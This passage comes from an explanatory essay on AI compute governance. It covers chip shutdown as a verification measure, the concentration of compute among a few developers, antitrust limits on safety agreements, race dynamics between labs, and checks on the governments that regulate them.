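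*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a simple response to these gaps. Inspectors would monitor declared sites continuously, and if they couldn't verify with the available methods that chips were following the rules, the owner would have to switch those chips off. Inspectors could easily check that the chips were off, because chips can't run without racks, cooling and network equipment. A shutdown would also stop all the chips' legitimate uses, so few governments are likely to accept it unless they already consider further training an extreme danger.

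### Does concentration make AI safer?

Concentration makes compute easy to govern, but it also gives a few companies a great deal of power. Five developers used between 38% and 47% of the AI compute in service at the end of 2025, and only they and a few others could train a model like GPT-6 Astra. Supervisors can get to know five developers well. Agreements are also easier to reach, because five companies form 10 pairs that have to trust each other, while 20 companies form 190.

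Rivals who make such agreements to slow down may be breaking competition law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive wants outside evaluators and an exemption that would let developers coordinate on safety. But an agreement to delay dangerous models could also protect the leading companies from competitors, and those companies would know better than any regulator which it was doing. Outside evaluators would reduce that risk if the companies couldn't choose or dismiss them.

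Developers can race each other even when there are only a few of them. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that can each give up some safety for speed. The fastest team wins, and the more safety it gave up, the more likely a disaster is. Adding teams can increase the danger, which supports concentration. But the danger also grows when the teams care more about beating each other, and when they know more about each other's progress. A team has room to be careful only if it has a long lead. The present situation looks more like a close race, since the ranges for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's compute overlap almost completely.

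Concentration also makes each failure more damaging. Thieves who copy the weights of a leading model get something only a few companies could have produced. A hidden flaw in one model affects everyone who relies on it. Chipmaking is concentrated too, so a war or earthquake in Taiwan could stop most production of advanced chips. However, a few sites are easier to guard than hundreds.

The hardest problem is how to oversee both the companies and the governments that regulate them. A government that can grant or refuse compute could favour its allies or shut out critics, and heavy rules can entrench companies that can afford to comply. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could itself concentrate power. Besides exempting small-scale computing, they recommend protecting privacy, using controls only for risks that justify action in advance, regularly reviewing which technologies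 need control, and giving those affected procedural safeguards. These measures limit how a government can use its powers, but they don't make it independent of companies whose models its agencies use.

One response is to give more organisations large clusters. That would reduce the leading developers' dominance, but it would also add developers to supervise and could speed up the race. Letting more organisations test the models avoids most of these problems, because inspecting a model takes much less compute than training one. Universities and public institutes can afford to rent enough GPUs to run a model the size of MAI-Base-1. They would still need the developers' permission, or a law that requires developers to give them access.
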